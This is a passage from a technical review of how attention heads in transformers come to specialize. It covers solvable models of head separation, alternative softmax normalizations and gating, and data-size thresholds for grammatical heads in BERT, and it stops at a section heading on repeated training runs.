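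Separate queries and keys don't always produce one plateau per direction, because a wider head can learn several directions in quick succession. Once the head's output strength has grown, its remaining query and key weights grow faster. With eight directions and heads of width 4, Zhang and colleagues saw long plateaus only before the heads learned the first and fifth directions.

This may explain an apparent disagreement with *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), which found similar training dynamics for merged and separate weights. Its model has a single head, and a head wide enough for every direction should have only one long plateau even with separate queries and keys.

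The single and multiple drops also appeared when Zhang and colleagues put softmax back. But they depend on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzes the same linear attention model under an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer that makes updates about equally large in all directions of a weight matrix. There, all the heads learn at the same time.

### From regression to language

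In these models, the data largely determine what the layer as a whole learns to compute, and the starting weights determine which head does which part. The signs of those weights can also determine whether a task gets one head or a pair, and their size can determine whether heads learn in sequence. Predicting how many heads a task will get therefore requires specifying the initialization as well as the data.

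Some of the theory also builds part of the answer into the starting weights. Chen and colleagues study heads that are aligned with the boundaries between tasks before training begins. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the initialization fixes the directions in advance, so training only rescales them. Neither result shows that a language model would learn such boundaries. The experiments with random starting weights are better evidence that heads can learn them, but those experiments involved two tasks and six inputs.

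More recent theory still relies on the main simplifications. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) drops softmax and merges the query and key weights into a single matrix. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) keeps softmax but also merges these weights, though it acknowledges that separate weights can lead to markedly different training. Such models can explain how a layer learns regression, but they do not reliably explain how its heads divide the work.

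Sharing heads is also unusually harmful in the regression tasks, because every prompt requires an answer to every task at the same position. In language, tasks that share a head may seldom compete for its attention, so fewer than two heads per task might be enough. Applying the 2N threshold also requires counting the tasks, which nobody has done for a language model.

The learned method is specific to linear rules. Chen and colleagues calculated what a single head trained on linear regression would do with a nonlinear function. With 25 inputs and long prompts, it would reproduce linear terms almost unchanged, but multiply a constant term by about 5 and shrink quadratic terms to about a fifth of their size. The positive–negative pair removes the constant, but the remainder is still approximately linear in the new input.

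## How training separates identical heads

In the regression models, the starting weights often determine which head takes which task. Sagitova and colleagues analyze a simpler case, in which the heads start out almost equally unaligned with all the features they need to learn. Their equations predict when the heads separate, which features they learn first and how they spread out, but not which head ends up in which role.

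### One hidden signal and several heads

Each sequence contains L tokens, and each token is a list of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. One token, at a random position, also carries a weak signal, and the layer has to output that token. The signal is a sum of F fixed directions k*_f, the features, each of length about 1:

signal = Σ_f θ_f k*_f

The feature directions never change, but the strengths θ_f can differ from sequence to sequence. In the main example, the first feature always has strength √2, while the second randomly has strength +√2 or −√2. This signal has length 2, while the token containing it has length about 100 when D = 10,000. A head can detect the signal only if the head's weights point partly along the features.

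Each head h has a single trainable vector k_h, which can absorb the query because the query is the same for every sequence. The head scores each token by its dot product with k_h, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The layer then averages the heads' results equally. The model has no value or output matrices, no residual stream and no further layers.

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the error easy to calculate. If *a* is the heads' average attention to the relevant token, the error per dimension is

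error = (1 − a)² + Σ (average attention to each other token)²

With five tokens, spreading attention evenly gives 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. Perfect attention gives 0.

### A few numbers describe the whole layer

Two kinds of overlap are enough to follow training:

- The *head–feature overlap* m_hf = k_h · k*_f measures how far head h points along feature f.
- The *head–head overlap* q_hh′ = k_h · k_h′ measures how similar two heads are. For a single head, q_hh is its squared length.

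On a token without the signal, a head's score is noise with variance q_hh, and the noise in two heads' scores has covariance q_hh′. On the token with the signal, the score also shifts by Σ_f θ_f m_hf. The overlaps therefore determine the distribution of all the scores, and so the average error.

The overlaps after a training step depend only on the overlaps before it, because the step, averaged over many sequences, moves each head only along the feature directions and the heads' own vectors. With two heads and two features at D = 10,000, we can therefore track seven numbers instead of 20,000 weights. Sagitova and colleagues found that the resulting equations agree very well with actual training at this size.

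Physicists developed this method in the 1990s for the *committee machine*, a network whose hidden units are interchangeable because it simply adds up their outputs. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla trained such a network, the student, to imitate a teacher network with fixed weights. In their example, both networks had three hidden units. Each student unit quickly reached the same overlap, about 0.26, with all three teacher units. The error then plateaued until small differences left over from the random start grew large enough to separate the units. Each student unit then came to match one teacher unit, and which one it matched was arbitrary.

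The heads in the attention model correspond to the committee machine's hidden units. In both models, permutation symmetry creates a saddle where training plateaus, and the optimizer affects how long training stays there. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent took longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units resembled one another. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the network's outputs, had no plateau when the learning rate was very low.

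### The heads move together, then apart

At the start of training, the heads have almost no overlap with any feature. Increasing a head's overlap with the constant feature raises the score of the relevant token in every sequence, so the error falls immediately and all the heads move in that direction. Increasing the overlap with the flipping feature raises that score in half the sequences and lowers it in the other half, so to a first approximation the two effects cancel.

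In a run with two heads, ten tokens and D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant feature at a training time (learning rate times number of steps) of about 1. They separated along the flipping feature only at about 10. If no feature has a nonzero average, the first phase doesn't happen and the heads initially stay near their starting point.

Smaller, second-order effects eventually drive the heads apart. Suppose there are five tokens and two heads, with overlaps m₁ and m₂ with a flipping feature of strength √2. If the heads have barely aligned with anything else, the formula of Sagitova and colleagues gives

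change in error ≈ 0.056 (m₁ + m₂)² − 0.096 (m₁² + m₂²)

Moving both heads to 0.1 raises the error by 0.0003. Moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 lowers it by 0.0019.

The second term is negative because softmax gains more from a higher score than it loses from a lower one, as long as the relevant token has less than half of the attention. With five tokens, raising its score by 1 increases its weight from 0.20 to 0.40, while lowering the score by 1 reduces it only to 0.08. The average is 0.24, so responding to the flipping feature helps even though the sign is random. With two tokens, the gain and the loss are equal, so the benefit disappears.

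The first term penalizes errors that the heads share. Two heads that point the same way miss the signal in the same sequences and respond to the same noise. If they point in opposite directions, one responds when the other doesn't, and much of the noise cancels. The heads separate here because that reduces their shared errors, whereas in the examples with "keep", separate heads stop two functions from interfering with each other.

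### Why the wait grows as log D

Gradient descent on the formula above changes the sum and the difference of the two overlaps at these rates:

rate of change of (m₁ − m₂) = 0.192 (m₁ − m₂)

rate of change of (m₁ + m₂) = −0.032 (m₁ + m₂)

The sum shrinks, while the difference grows exponentially. If the difference starts at δ₀ and grows at a rate c, it reaches δ after a time of

(1/c) log(δ/δ₀)

Random starting weights make the heads differ, but a random vector of length 1 has an overlap of only about 1/√D with a feature. If each head's vector starts with that length, δ₀ is about 1/√D as well, which gives:

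| D | Starting difference | Time to reach 0.2, in units of 1/c | Time to reach 1, in units of 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

Making the vectors 100 times as long adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the wait, whatever the threshold. If the threshold is 1, the wait grows by about half. The number of training sequences grows much faster, because a larger D requires smaller steps. Separation takes somewhat more than D log D sequences, and D log D is about 150 times as large at D = 1,000,000 as at D = 10,000. These counts assume new sequences at every step. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) instead examines a fixed dataset, whose size can determine whether the heads specialize at all.

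Committee machines behave similarly. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) found only a slightly longer plateau with 10 million inputs than with 100,000.

Chance affects the wait only modestly. If a run starts with half the usual difference, its wait is 0.69/c longer, which is 15% of the usual 4.6/c at D = 10,000. This percentage shrinks as D grows. Sagitova and colleagues therefore conjecture that the separation time divided by log D approaches the same value in every run. They support this with a heuristic argument and simulations of 100 runs per setting, in which the spread narrowed as D increased.

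The logarithmic wait depends on how the model represents a head. In the regression model with several tasks per prompt, halving the starting attention strength doubled the wait, because each of a head's two strengths grew at a rate proportional to the other and to the remaining small weights. Here each head has only one trainable vector, so halving its starting difference adds only 0.69/c to the wait. The wait for a real head, whose four matrices all start small, might be much longer than the log D estimate.

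The logarithm does appear in at least one model that trains more of the weights. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer model with trainable token vectors, queries, keys and output weights. They prove that when training starts at a distance ε from a saddle, a linear approximation describes the training for a time of order log(1/ε). Their model has one frequent token and many rare ones. If the rare tokens are equally frequent, training eventually gets stuck before separating them, and small differences in frequency allow it to continue. Data can break the symmetry between tokens in this way, but not between heads.

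### Order, even splits and late moves

The growth rate c is proportional to the variance of a feature's strength. A feature with variance 8 grows four times as fast as one with variance 2, so the heads separate along it first. They separate along features with equal variances at the same time. Halving the variance doubles the wait here, whereas it quadrupled the wait in regression with linear attention, which also produced a fixed order.

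The cost of shared errors also explains how the heads spread out. With H heads, that cost depends on the square of the sum m₁ + m₂ + … + m_H. It vanishes when the overlaps add up to zero, so about half of the heads tend to align positively with the feature and half negatively. When a weaker feature emerges later, the heads tend to divide along it in a pattern perpendicular to the earlier one. For four heads and two features, this gives:

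| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | + | + |
| Head B | + | − |
| Head C | − | + |
| Head D | − | − |

If feature 2 had followed the same pattern as feature 1, heads A and B would be duplicates, as would C and D. Three features have eight possible combinations of signs, and in the simulations eight softmax heads spread over all of them. Each feature affects every head, and the heads differ only in their combinations of signs.

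The split isn't always even at first. If independent coin tosses set the signs of eight heads, exactly four would be positive only 27% of the time. In one simulation with eight heads, some started on the wrong side and later crossed over, which Sagitova and colleagues call an excursion, and the split was even by the end. They take this as a sign that gradient descent can avoid poor local solutions in this model, though they don't prove that misplaced heads always recover.

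A strong constant feature limits how far heads diverge. When Sagitova and colleagues varied the strengths of the two features, two heads ended training more similar if the constant feature was stronger and less similar if the flipping feature was stronger.

The theory therefore predicts the approximate timing, the order of the features and the tendency toward an even split, but not which head takes which role. To reproduce a particular run, Sagitova and colleagues had to enter that run's measured starting overlaps into the equations. The final arrangement can also depend on the initialization, especially when there are more heads than distinct roles.

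### Why a softmax head cannot switch off

A head aligned with +k* gives a high score to a token containing +k* and a low score to a token containing −k*. Its softmax weights must still add up to one, so in the second case it attends to irrelevant tokens, and the layer averages them into its output.

Suppose one of five tokens is relevant. An aligned head gives it a score of 8, an opposite head gives it −8, and both give every other token 0. The aligned head then puts almost all its attention on the relevant token. The opposite head puts about 0.25 of its attention on each of the other four, which leaves the layer with an error of 0.31.

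Training can't remove this error by giving the heads different output strengths, because the signal's sign determines which of the two heads is useful. Weakening a head to reduce its error for one sign also weakens its useful output for the other. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if a signal and its opposite both occur with a fixed probability, the error of softmax attention doesn't approach zero, even when each head has a learned output strength. In their simulations with normally distributed feature strengths, the softmax error leveled off as the signal grew stronger.

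Surplus heads caused no such trouble in regression. The unused heads that He and colleagues found had output strengths near zero, and if a head is useless in every prompt, its output can stay near zero without harm. The heads in the signal-finding task, by contrast, are useful in some sequences and harmful in others.

An alternative called *softmax-1* adds a term to the denominator:

weight on token ℓ = v exp(s_ℓ) / (exp(b_h) + Σ exp(s))

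If all of a head's scores are well below the learned threshold b_h, its weights add up to much less than one, so the head is nearly off. The common factor v makes up for the heads that are off.

*Bayes-softmax* goes further and makes the heads share one denominator:

average weight on token ℓ = Σ_h exp(s_hℓ + b_h) / Σ_h′ Σ_ℓ′ exp(s_h′ℓ′ + b_h′)

A head with a very high score now takes weight away from all the others. Softmax-1 switches a head off because of its own scores, whereas Bayes-softmax also takes into account how confident the other heads are. For the two heads above, with b = 4 and v = 2 for softmax-1 and no biases for Bayes-softmax, the results are:

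| | Average weight on the relevant token | Average weight on each other token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.499 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Softmax-1 | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.0016 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.997 | 0.0007 | 0.00001 |

### When heads learn single features

The formula for Bayes-softmax comes from the probability that each token is the relevant one. If the signal has only a few possible values, the ideal answer is a sum of exponentials, one for each value. Bayes-softmax can reproduce this sum exactly with one head per value, and its biases then reflect how common and how strong each signal is. When each sequence contained exactly one of four features, trained layers with four or more heads reached the best possible error. When the four features varied continuously in strength, there was no exact number of heads, but five came close to the best possible error.

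Changing the normalization also changed what individual heads learned. With features of varying strength, Bayes-softmax heads each tended to align with one feature, either positively or negatively, while softmax and softmax-1 heads learned mixtures of features. This is probably because a softmax head has equal weight in every sequence, so it has to be somewhat useful whatever the signal. A Bayes-softmax head can concentrate on one feature while other heads handle the remaining sequences.

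Sagitova and colleagues repeated the comparison with images. Each sequence had five patches of noise, one of which also contained a faint handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and the layer had ten heads. The softmax heads learned blurred combinations of several digits. The Bayes-softmax heads learned clearly distinct digit patterns, and both alternatives had a lower error than softmax. As predicted, the rescaled separation time for each digit settled on its own value as the starting weights were made smaller. The other four patches were still pure noise, so this task is much easier than finding one relevant word among many plausible ones.

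Sagitova and colleagues measured how much the heads depend on one another by pruning layers on the original task, with eight heads for four features. They removed the least important head at each step and rescaled the output to compensate. Removing about four heads did little harm to any of the three types of attention. Beyond that, softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax deteriorated more sharply than softmax, and their losses varied more between runs. The less specialized softmax heads each carry a mixture of features and can partly replace one another, so softmax layers withstood heavy pruning better despite performing worse when intact.

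### Gates in language models

Language models have more ways to suppress a head's unneeded output than the single-layer model does. The pruning studies found that many heads direct unneeded attention to the first token, and a model can make that token's value vector small so that attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. Value matrices and later layers can also separate relevant from irrelevant information when the two lie in different subspaces, whereas in the single-layer model they occupy the same space. It is an open question how much a built-in switch for turning heads off adds to these mechanisms in language models.

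Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head a gate that depends on the current token:

gated output = sigmoid(w_h · x_i) × head output

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They tested the gate in a model with 15 billion parameters and 32 query heads per layer, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Change to the model | Parameters added (millions) | Perplexity |
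|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 16 more query heads per layer | 201 | 5.953 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| A separate gate for every coordinate of every head | 201 | 5.761 |
| A gate for every coordinate, shared by all heads | 201 | 5.801 |

Giving each head a single gate value helped more than adding 16 heads. With the finest-grained gates, average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, which suggests that attending to that token had been a substitute for switching a head off.

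But switching off individual heads can't be the whole explanation. The shared gate in the last row can't close one head while leaving the others open, yet it achieved 85% of the perplexity gain of separate gates. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets the value and output matrices together compute more than a single linear map, and partly to the sparse outputs the gate produces.

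Softmax-1 is itself a kind of gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a term exp(b) to the denominator is the same as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by

sigmoid(log Σ exp(s) − b)

For the opposite head in the example, this is sigmoid(1.39 − 4) ≈ 0.07, so the head keeps 7% of its output, while the aligned head keeps 98%. Qiu and colleagues' gate depends on the current token instead of the scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a released model with one such gate per head, reports that these gates consistently outperformed a fixed extra term in the denominator.

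Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, isolated the benefit of abstention, Wang's term for letting a head do nothing. The experiment used softmax-1 with a learned threshold for each head and no other gate, in language models from 10 million to 350 million parameters. This reduced loss by 0.0185 at the smallest size and by 0.0052 at 124 million parameters. At 350 million, the reduction averaged 0.0103 but ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0271 across three runs.

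The heads nevertheless used the option more as the models grew, and the share of attention going to the extra term, and so to nothing, rose from 12% to 54%. Wang's explanation is that larger ordinary models become better at imitating abstention. At 124 million parameters, the ordinary model put 6% of its attention on the first token, whose value vectors were less than half as long as those of later tokens. At 350 million, the share was 11% and the vectors were shorter still. The noise from unaligned heads in the single-layer model is therefore probably a much smaller problem in language models, which learn to avoid most of it without a special mechanism.

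Abstention still protected the models when Wang deliberately added noise, mixing value vectors from unrelated texts into the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. With a moderate amount of noise, the loss of the ordinary 124-million-parameter model rose by 0.110, compared with 0.021 for the model that could abstain. The model that could abstain took in less of the noise because it had put 20% of its attention on the affected vectors, compared with 36% for the ordinary model. Abstention couldn't remove noise from the vectors the model did read, but gates that depend on each value vector's own content can. At 350 million parameters, these gates reduced the loss further, by about as much as abstention had.

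Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Wang measured whether heads that can switch off also become more specialized. In the single-layer model, softmax-1 reduced the error, but each head still learned a mixture of features. Only normalizing across heads produced one feature per head. If language models behave the same way, the gates now in use would let heads switch off without making them easier to interpret. One could test this by comparing two models that differ only in their gates and counting the unrelated functions each head performs.

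## How much data specialized heads need

Sagitova and colleagues model a layer that receives new sequences at every training step, so heads that separate later have seen more data by then. They expected sharp transitions to appear also when layers are trained on fixed datasets of increasing size. In *Attention Head Specialization* (November 2026), Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová varied dataset size instead of training length. They found sharp transitions in a solvable model and a similar change in a small language model.

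### Grammatical heads in a small BERT

BERT models learn by filling in hidden words. Catteau and colleagues trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of N sequences from books and Wikipedia, each 128 tokens long. They did five runs for each of 21 values of N between 1,000 and 60,000. The five runs used the same text but differed in starting weights, example order and dropout. Each sequence kept the same hidden words throughout, so repeating it added no new examples. A run of 10,000 steps went through the largest dataset about 43 times and the smallest 2,560 times. The researchers used early stopping, keeping the version from each run with the lowest loss on separate text.

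The researchers scored each head by how well it recovered grammatical parents. In "The dog chased a red ball", the parent of "the" is "dog", the parent of "dog" and "ball" is "chased", and the parent of "a" and "red" is "ball". A head recovers a word's parent if, of all the other words, the parent gets the most of that word's attention. The researchers also tried the reverse direction, from parent to word. The *unlabeled attachment score* is the share of parents that the best single head recovers, measured here on 1,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

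Models trained on small datasets soon overfitted, and the score rose abruptly only when the dataset was large enough. The transition lies between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, or about 128,000 and 7.7 million tokens. Above it, the score leveled off. The five runs differed most near the transition. Learning rates from half to four times the standard one produced the same rise and plateau, with two runs at each rate.

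Heads can produce a high attachment score without tracking grammar. In the example sentence, a head that always attends to the next word recovers three of the five parents. Voita and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each head with a guess based on the usual distance between related words. The attachment score includes no such comparison, so part of the rise could come from positional heads.

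The overall score also depends on one head, so it can't show that several heads divided the work. The researchers computed a separate score for each grammatical relation, using the best head for that relation. The scores for the four most common relations, including those between articles and nouns and between subjects and verbs, all rose at the same dataset size. But the same head could be the best at several relations, so these scores don't show that the heads divided the work either.

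### Heads that differ only in noise

The solvable model uses the signal-finding task of Sagitova and colleagues, in its simplest version with two heads, a constant feature and a flipping one. The difference is that the dataset now has a fixed size, and training minimizes

error summed over the N sequences + (λ/2) × sum of the squared weights

The second term is the same regularization penalty as in weight decay, and λ sets its strength. Catteau and colleagues measure the amount of data as α = N/D, the number of sequences divided by the token dimension. With D = 2,000, for example, α = 3 means 6,000 sequences. Their theory describes the weights that give this objective its lowest possible value, regardless of how an optimizer reaches them.

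As before, m_hf measures how far head h points along feature f, and q_hh′ measures the overlap between two heads. From the latter, one can calculate half the squared distance between the two heads:

q⊥ = (q₁₁ + q₂₂ − 2q₁₂) / 2

Three kinds of solution, or phases, are possible:

- *Identical heads* both point equally along the constant feature and ignore the flipping one (m₁₂ = m₂₂ = 0). They don't differ in any other direction either, so q⊥ = 0.
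- *Heads that differ only in noise* also point equally along the constant feature and ignore the flipping one, but q⊥ is above zero.
- *Specialized heads* point in opposite directions along the flipping feature (m₁₂ = −m₂₂, and neither is zero), so each responds to one of its signs.

In the invented example below, the three numbers for each head are its components along the constant feature, the flipping feature and a direction that contains only noise:

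| Phase | Head 1 | Head 2 | m₁₂ and m₂₂ | q⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Different only in noise | (0.5, 0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0, −0.3) | 0 and 0 | 0.18 |
| Specialized heads | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | (0.5, −0.3, 0) | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.18 |

The weights of the two heads are equally far apart in the last two rows, and the attention patterns differ in both. Yet the heads in the middle row have learned nothing about the flipping feature. They differ because a small dataset contains accidental patterns, and two heads pointing in different noise directions can fit more of these patterns than two identical heads can. The training objective itself therefore produces differentiation without specialization, even when the optimizer works correctly.

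Researchers can recognize this phase in the solvable model because they know the features. In a language model, they would have to test whether the difference between two heads helps on text outside the training set. The attachment score can't reveal such a phase in BERT-Small because it measures how well heads match grammar, not how much they differ from one another.

Regularization removes the middle phase by penalizing solutions that fit noise. Above a certain λ, adding data takes the layer directly from identical heads to specialized ones. Below it, the noise-fitting solution can have the lowest objective over a range of dataset sizes, which delays specialization. Very strong regularization also increases the amount of data needed, because learning the flipping feature must reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The layer therefore needs the least data to specialize at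 some intermediate λ.

### Weaker features need more data

When the signal has no constant part, heads can't find the relevant token until they specialize. Catteau and colleagues studied this case with four heads and two features whose strengths vary around zero, with variances of 5 and 4. With little data, the heads recovered neither feature, and the error on new sequences at first rose as the dataset grew, because the layer fitted noise. The heads recovered the stronger feature once the dataset passed one threshold, and also the weaker one once it passed a second. When the variances were equal, both features appeared at the same threshold.

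The researchers call this cascade a statistical form of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simpler patterns first. In training-time theories, the same order can arise because the optimizer finds some directions faster than others. Here, the best solution for the available data lacks the weaker feature, so training longer on the same data wouldn't add it.

The data may already contain enough information about a feature that the heads ignore. An ideal method that knows how the data were generated can begin to recover a feature of variance ν once

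α > 1/ν²

This gives 0.04 for the stronger feature and 0.0625 for the weaker one, or 160 and 250 sequences when D = 4,000. The attention layer has higher thresholds. The amount of data that specialization requires therefore depends partly on the layer and its regularization.

A cascade also appeared in a transformer trained to predict the next token of an artificial sequence. The next token depended on three groups of earlier positions of differing importance. As the dataset grew, the trained model's predictions matched those of reference predictors that used one group, then two, then all three. This task is closer to language modeling because it has correlated tokens and the usual next-token objective. However, the comparison covers only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show which heads read which positions.

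The BERT-Small results show no such order, since the four common relations appeared together. These relations may be about equally easy to learn. Most of the tested dataset sizes were 3,000 sequences apart, so the tests could also have missed smaller differences between thresholds. The prediction of a cascade among grammatical relations therefore still lacks evidence.

### Data and time share a curvature

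The amount of data at which heads specialize and the time at which they separate depend on the same property of the error. Suppose all weights start near zero, and let m be the heads' overlap with the strongest feature, in the pattern across heads that reduces the error fastest. The average error on new data then falls by about ½Cm², where C is the curvature of the error in that direction. With a fixed dataset, the objective per dimension changes by

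½ (λ − αC) m²

If αC is less than λ, the penalty exceeds the gain and the best value of m is zero. If αC is greater than λ, moving away from zero pays off. The critical amount of data is therefore

α_c = λ/C

During training on new sequences, C is also the growth rate that sets the logarithmic wait before the heads separate. For starting weights of size η, they separate at a training time τ of about

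τ_c = (1/C) log(√D/η)

Dividing α_c by λ and τ_c by the logarithm gives 1/C in both cases.

Catteau and colleagues checked this with two heads, five tokens and a single feature of variance 8. After adjusting for a factor of ½ in the definition of the error, the error formula of Sagitova and colleagues gives C ≈ 0.38, so 1/C ≈ 2.6. With λ = 3, D = 5,000 and η = 0.001, the heads should specialize at α ≈ 7.8, or about 39,000 sequences, and separate during training at τ ≈ 29. In the simulations, both rescaled thresholds were close to 1/C.

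The exact link holds only for the first feature that the heads learn, in the version of the task without a constant feature. On the data side, λ and α must both be very large, with a fixed ratio between them, so that the layer fits no noise. This rules out the middle phase. On the time side, training must use infinitely small steps, new data and no regularization, and the starting weights must shrink toward zero after D has become very large. The researchers expect the same mechanism under more realistic conditions, but with different values for the two thresholds.

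The formula also does not convert training steps into a dataset size. The time τ_c depends on the starting weights and not on λ, whereas the reverse is true of α_c. An optimizer that escapes the saddle faster would reduce τ_c and leave α_c unchanged, provided that it reaches the same minimum.

### From the solvable model to BERT

The theory of the three phases rests on the *replica method*, a heuristic from statistical physics that averages over random datasets by imagining several copies of the layer fitted to the same data. To solve the equations, the researchers assume *replica symmetry*, meaning that all pairs of copies are equally similar. The assumption is safe for many problems whose objective has a single minimum, but the objective of an attention layer can have several.

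The assumption needs the most scrutiny at low regularization, where the middle phase occurs. The evidence for it comes from simulations in which Catteau and colleagues trained layers with D between 2,000 and 6,000 from random starting weights, mostly ten times per setting. The overlaps and errors agreed with the theory, including in a case with λ = 0.065 where the heads differed only in noise. This agreement makes the phase credible in this model but doesn't prove it.

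Early stopping creates a larger gap between the theory and BERT-Small. The theory describes the minimum of a regularized objective, while the BERT experiment selects a checkpoint from training. Suppose grammatical heads take 3,000 steps to form, and a model with little data starts to overfit after 1,000. The selected checkpoint would lack these heads even if the best weights for that dataset included them. The threshold would then be the amount of data at which heads form before overfitting starts.

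Longer runs make this explanation less likely but don't exclude it. Catteau and colleagues also trained models on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences for 15,000 steps, continuing past the lowest validation loss. The abrupt rise still required a large enough dataset. However, a model that has memorized its training set has little error left to make new heads form. They acknowledge that early stopping makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate, and propose training regularized models to convergence and checking whether different training procedures give the same threshold.

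Even a perfect version of this experiment couldn't prove that BERT has a true phase transition. Strictly, a phase transition is a kink or jump in a quantity that appears when a system becomes infinitely large. In a finite model, the quantity follows a steep but smooth curve. Training BERT models of several sizes would show whether the curve gets steeper with size, as the theory predicts, but the experiment used only one size.

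The greater variation between runs near the transition is suggestive for a similar reason. In physics, fluctuations grow near transitions where a quantity rises continuously from zero, as the overlaps do in the solvable model. But any steep curve produces some extra variation. If the score rose by 0.3 over 6,000 sequences and two runs had thresholds 1,000 sequences apart, their scores would differ by 0.05 on the slope and by almost nothing on the plateau. All the runs used the same text, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much the threshold would shift with a different sample.

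### Sudden syntax acquisition during training

The BERT-Small experiment adapts an earlier one that followed grammatical heads over training time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) trained the 12-layer BERT-Base three times. In each run, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score spiked at the start of this drop and then leveled off. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence over a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Continuous measures also changed abruptly, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the jumps.

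To find out whether the models needed this kind of attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Attention between connected words rewarded | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Attention between connected words penalized | 2.02 | 0.67 |
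| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalizing attention from a word to its grammatical neighbor throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. This result is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because the model had all of training to find another solution. But the penalty applies to any head that attends this way, whatever the purpose. The result therefore shows that models need to move information between these words, and is weaker evidence that they need a dedicated head for each relation.

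Rewarding grammatical attention left the BLiMP score unchanged and made the loss much worse. Across ordinary runs with different random seeds, the attachment score didn't correlate with the model's abilities. Penalizing grammatical attention briefly, early in training, slightly improved the loss, apparently because it let the model learn another useful strategy first, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the spike in grammatical attention never came. Two models trained on the same data could therefore end up with different heads, depending on when the penalty ended. A theory based only on the best solution for a dataset leaves out this dependence on training history.

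By step 20,000, these models had processed about 5.1 million sequences of 512 tokens. The experiment can't show whether they needed that much data or that many updates. BERT-Small provides some evidence that the amount of data itself matters, because thousands of passes over a small dataset didn't have the same effect as a larger dataset. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, since the models differ in size, sequence length and learning-rate schedule.

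### A single head can also appear suddenly

An abrupt change with more data doesn't require heads to separate from one another. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied a layer with only one head, which had to output the previous token at every position. Induction heads rely on this kind of previous-token head.

Lavie and colleagues calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights. They reduced the pattern to a mixture of even attention to all tokens and attention to the previous token alone. With softmax, these correspond to two competing solutions, and the solutions between them are less probable. Even attention is more probable when data are scarce. At about 300 training sequences in their main example, the most probable solution jumps to attention to the previous token. Models trained in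 the usual way jumped at the same point.

Physicists call this a *first-order* transition. The transitions in the model of Catteau and colleagues are *second-order*, because the overlaps grow continuously from zero once the dataset passes the threshold. Both models use softmax, so softmax alone doesn't determine the type, but it did matter in the copying task. When Lavie and colleagues replaced it with linear attention, the layer first ignored the context, then attended to all tokens equally, and only gradually shifted toward the previous token. Linear attention also needed more data for long sequences. For sequences of L tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the number of training sequences needed to shift to copying grows as √V × L^1.5 with linear attention and as L(log L)² with softmax.

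The type of transition affects whether it can be predicted. Before a second-order transition, growing fluctuations can serve as a warning. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no such signal, which would make the onset of copying unpredictable from the model's behavior. Catteau and colleagues suggest using variation between runs to locate transitions in language models, but this might fail for heads that appear the way the copy head does. It is still unknown which type of transition the grammatical heads in BERT go through.

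The copying theory also simplifies the problem by assuming a very wide layer, strong regularization and tokens drawn uniformly at random. Its training data specify the correct token to copy, whereas language models have to learn to copy because it helps predict the next token. Lavie and colleagues suggest studying a two-layer model next, to find out whether the jump changes when the copy head has to develop together with the induction head that uses it.

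## What recurs when a model is trained again

The BERT-Small runs near the data threshold had the same architecture and training text but different random seeds, and they scored differently on grammar. The seed sets a model's starting weights and usually also the order of its training examples. Training a model again with a new seed therefore helps separate the effects of the architecture and data from those of chance.

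Four things could recur: the set of roles that heads fill, the number of heads in each role, the layer where a role appears, and the index of the head that fills it. The index can recur only by chance, because permutation symmetry makes every head in a layer equally likely to fill a given role. If one of a layer's eight heads fills some role in each run, its index will match in two runs one time in eight.

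Heads in different layers aren't interchangeable, because a head in a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote, but not the reverse. The architecture can therefore favor a particular layer for a role, though it doesn't have to.

### Four runs of a two-layer model

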